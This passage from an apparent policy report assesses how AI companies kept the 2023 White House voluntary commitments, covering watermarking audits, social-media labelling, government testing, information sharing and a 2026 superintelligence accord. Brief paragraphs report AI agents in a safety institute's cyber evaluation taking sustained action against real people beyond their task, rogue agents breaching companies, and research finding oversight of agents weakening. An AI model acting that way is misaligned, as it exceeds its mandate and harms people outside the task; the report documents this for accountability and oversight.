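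The signatories did much better than that. The sample included products from five of them, and all five marked their output.

| Signatory | Product | Machine-readable mark | Visible label on a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | C2PA data | No |
| Google | Gemini | Invisible watermark and metadata | No |
| Adobe | Firefly | C2PA data | Yes |
| Microsoft | Bing Image Creator | C2PA data | No |
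| Stability AI | DreamStudio | Invisible watermark | No |

The researchers also gave credit for marks that a provider described in its documentation, so a positive result does not always mean they detected a signal. The sample did not include Amazon's or Meta's generators.

The pledge probably did not make the difference. Ten of the systems came from companies that build their own model and run their own app. All four signatories among these companies marked their images, but so did four of the other six, including Midjourney and xAI. Large developers have their own reasons to mark their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that models get worse when trained on AI-generated content, so developers benefit from being able to recognise it.

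The marks often disappear when other people run a company's model. Stability AI's letter to the Brennan Center did not make clear whether downloaded copies of its models tag their images. The Maastricht researchers found a mark in images from the company's own DreamStudio, but none in images from its Stable Diffusion XL model when they ran it through a tool on Hugging Face.

Metadata was the most common mark, used by 12 of the 50 systems, and it is easy to remove. Eight systems used an invisible watermark, which is generally harder to remove. Only nine put a visible label on the image, and in five of those the user could remove it by ticking a box or paying. The pledge allows hidden marks, so a company can fully comply while an ordinary viewer sees nothing unusual. The viewer then depends on a website to read the mark and display a label.

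### Labels on social media

Social media platforms mostly fail to label AI-generated content. For an audit in October 2025, the online publication Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

Indicator ran another audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67% of the content. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram, which Meta owns, labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. The two audits used different material, so they are poor evidence of whether labelling got better or worse between them.

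In a smaller test recorded in the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had C2PA data, and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the data or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was synthetic. The test used only one video, but the same failure on all eight platforms is unlikely to be chance.

Some of the trouble is technical. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, examined the March results and found that companies were writing the same information in different places. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta used an older kind of metadata that the other platforms apparently did not read. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, but Pinterest detected only OpenAI's version. OpenAI has joined the C2PA steering committee, but this does little for people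 watching a clip on a site that removes the data.

Few of these failures break the commitments, which require companies to mark what their generators produce but don't require platforms to show the mark. Google and Meta still have less excuse than OpenAI when a label doesn't reach viewers, because they run both generators and platforms.

The pledge requires companies to build tools for checking whether content came from their systems. In August 2026, Indicator looked for such tools from thirteen companies. It found them for six and fooled all but one of the tools.

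### Apple's images

Before Apple signed the commitments, it promised to label images from Image Playground, its image generator. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company would "mark up the metadata" of these images, iMore reported in June 2024 in *Apple to follow TikTok lead on AI-generated content*. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Apple had begun to do so by the end of 2024.

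Two years after the promise, Apple announced a stronger measure. Every image from the new version of Image Playground will carry Google's hidden SynthID watermark, according to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026). PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026) adds that real photos edited with Apple's AI features will also carry the watermark. The new Image Playground comes with iOS 27 and the matching iPad and Mac systems. A watermark in the pixels should survive reposting better than metadata would. But this is Apple's own announcement, and it warrants the same caution as the other companies' announcements did before anyone checked their files.

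Apple was probably not in breach during the two years in between. The pledge exempts content that people can readily distinguish from reality, and MacRumors describes the 2026 version as the first that can make photorealistic pictures. Apple could have argued that nobody would mistake its earlier cartoons for photographs, but that argument would not work for the new model.

The pledge may not be the reason for the change either. A legal deadline backed by fines seems a likelier cause than a promise to a president who had left office. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. When Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote, this duty was due to apply from August 2026, and Apple made its announcement two months before that date.

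### Outside testing of models

Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), still tests frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from this testing that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. EPIC had complained in 2024 that outsiders did not know the results of companies' red-teaming. In this case, a government body published a finding that companies would have been reluctant to publicize.

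AISI depends on cooperation to do this work. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes AISI's partnership with industry and says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. In the same post, AISI argues that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. But the red-teaming duty in the 2023 commitments covers "major public releases", so a company that kept a dangerous model for its own staff would have no clear duty under the pledge to test it.

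Testing itself has also become hazardous. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. AISI described the incident as one of several across the sector. The 2023 commitments include testing for cyber capabilities and self-copying but do not address how to keep the tests from causing harm.

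In its July 2026 update, Anthropic names AISI, METR and the US government's testing centre as outside evaluators. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which independent reviewers may examine. These reports go further than the system cards that companies offered as evidence in 2024, because Anthropic has to argue in them that going ahead is acceptable, and reviewers can disagree with the argument.

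The American government's own arrangements are harder to follow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The following month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a company agrees to when it takes part, whereas the 2023 commitments were public, though vague.

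The government has also used measures that are not voluntary. At the end of June 2026 the Commerce Department lifted restrictions it had placed on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Imposing and lifting restrictions model by model gives companies a reason to cooperate with testers, but it does not establish a settled standard for the tests.

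### Information sharing with government and between companies

The 2024 agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models went beyond the text of the commitments, which did not require companies to work with any particular agency. The agreements also let the government learn about a model without relying on the company's own account.

Anthropic continued to work with the US institute after the change of president. It had named the institute among its outside testers in November 2024. By August 2025 the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Anthropic named it under its new title. The company's July 2026 page lists work with the centre under both testing and information sharing. These entries do not show which models the government tested or what it learned.

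The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story noted concerns about the centre's independence, which matter for this pledge because companies may be less frank about a model's weaknesses if they expect the information to reach political staff.

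There is less evidence about sharing between companies. In January 2025 OpenAI still described the Frontier Model Forum's confidential warning system as a plan. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced in 2026 that it planned to extend its information sharing beyond its members to a broader range of outside organisations. This suggests that members already had some working channel, but the public cannot tell whether a company has ever used it to pass on a serious warning.

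### The end of the executive order and Anthropic's web page

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, which retells a TechCrunch report, summarizes critics' argument that the order's reporting requirements were too burdensome and forced companies to reveal trade secrets. Trump then signed his own order directing agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias".

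The revocation did not cancel the commitments, which companies had made before the order existed and which were never legally binding. But the companies no longer had an administration that cared whether they kept them.

The commitments disappeared from Anthropic's web page in March 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the removal and saw that a separate Biden-era pledge on image-based sexual abuse remained. Anthropic repeated that it stood by the commitments and told TechCrunch it would add a section showing where its progress matched them.

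By August 2025, the White House commitments were back on Anthropic's list of voluntary pledges, fourth of eight. They had also been fourth in November 2024. The promised matching of entries to these commitments is harder to find. Under outside testing and information sharing, the August 2025 and July 2026 pages cite a G7 code of conduct and pledges from the Seoul summit as the related commitments, but not the White House ones. This looks more like neglect than a decision to withdraw, and it is weak evidence of how Anthropic tests its models.

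### Whether the commitments have expired

The Midas Project argued that the commitments had no time limit and did not depend on who was president. That is nearly right, except that they lapse once regulations on largely the same issues come into force.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so the condition had not been met at the federal level. But the text doesn't specify whose regulations count, and a company could point to two other sources of law.

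California's SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the law that covers testing for weapons and cyber risks, protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. Those subjects overlap a good deal with the voluntary pledges on red-teaming and security. The EU's AI Act covers watermarking and requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

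Together, these laws address several of the eight commitments, and they probably matter more than the pledges do for a company that sells in both places. Treating the commitments as expired would still be hard to justify, because they were promises to the American government about the American public, and neither a European law nor one state's law is an obvious replacement. The laws also don't clearly cover the softer pledges, such as building AI to help with cancer and climate change. The state law's future has been less certain since December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order to curb the states' power to regulate AI.

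The commitments appear to remain in effect, but this has few practical consequences because a signatory would face no penalty for dropping them.

### A new accord in 2026

The Trump administration has also obtained voluntary pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking with self-regulation. The accord is therefore not the kind of regulation that would end the 2023 commitments.

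The accord does address the main design flaw of the voluntary commitments, the lack of anyone to check on the companies. It had no dates, but the six companies agreed to some in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

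Dates like these make it possible to identify a company that does nothing, which the 2023 text rarely did. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan notes that the audit itself has no deadline. The accord also has far fewer signatories. Only five of the sixteen companies that signed the Biden commitments have joined it, and Apple, Amazon and Microsoft have not.
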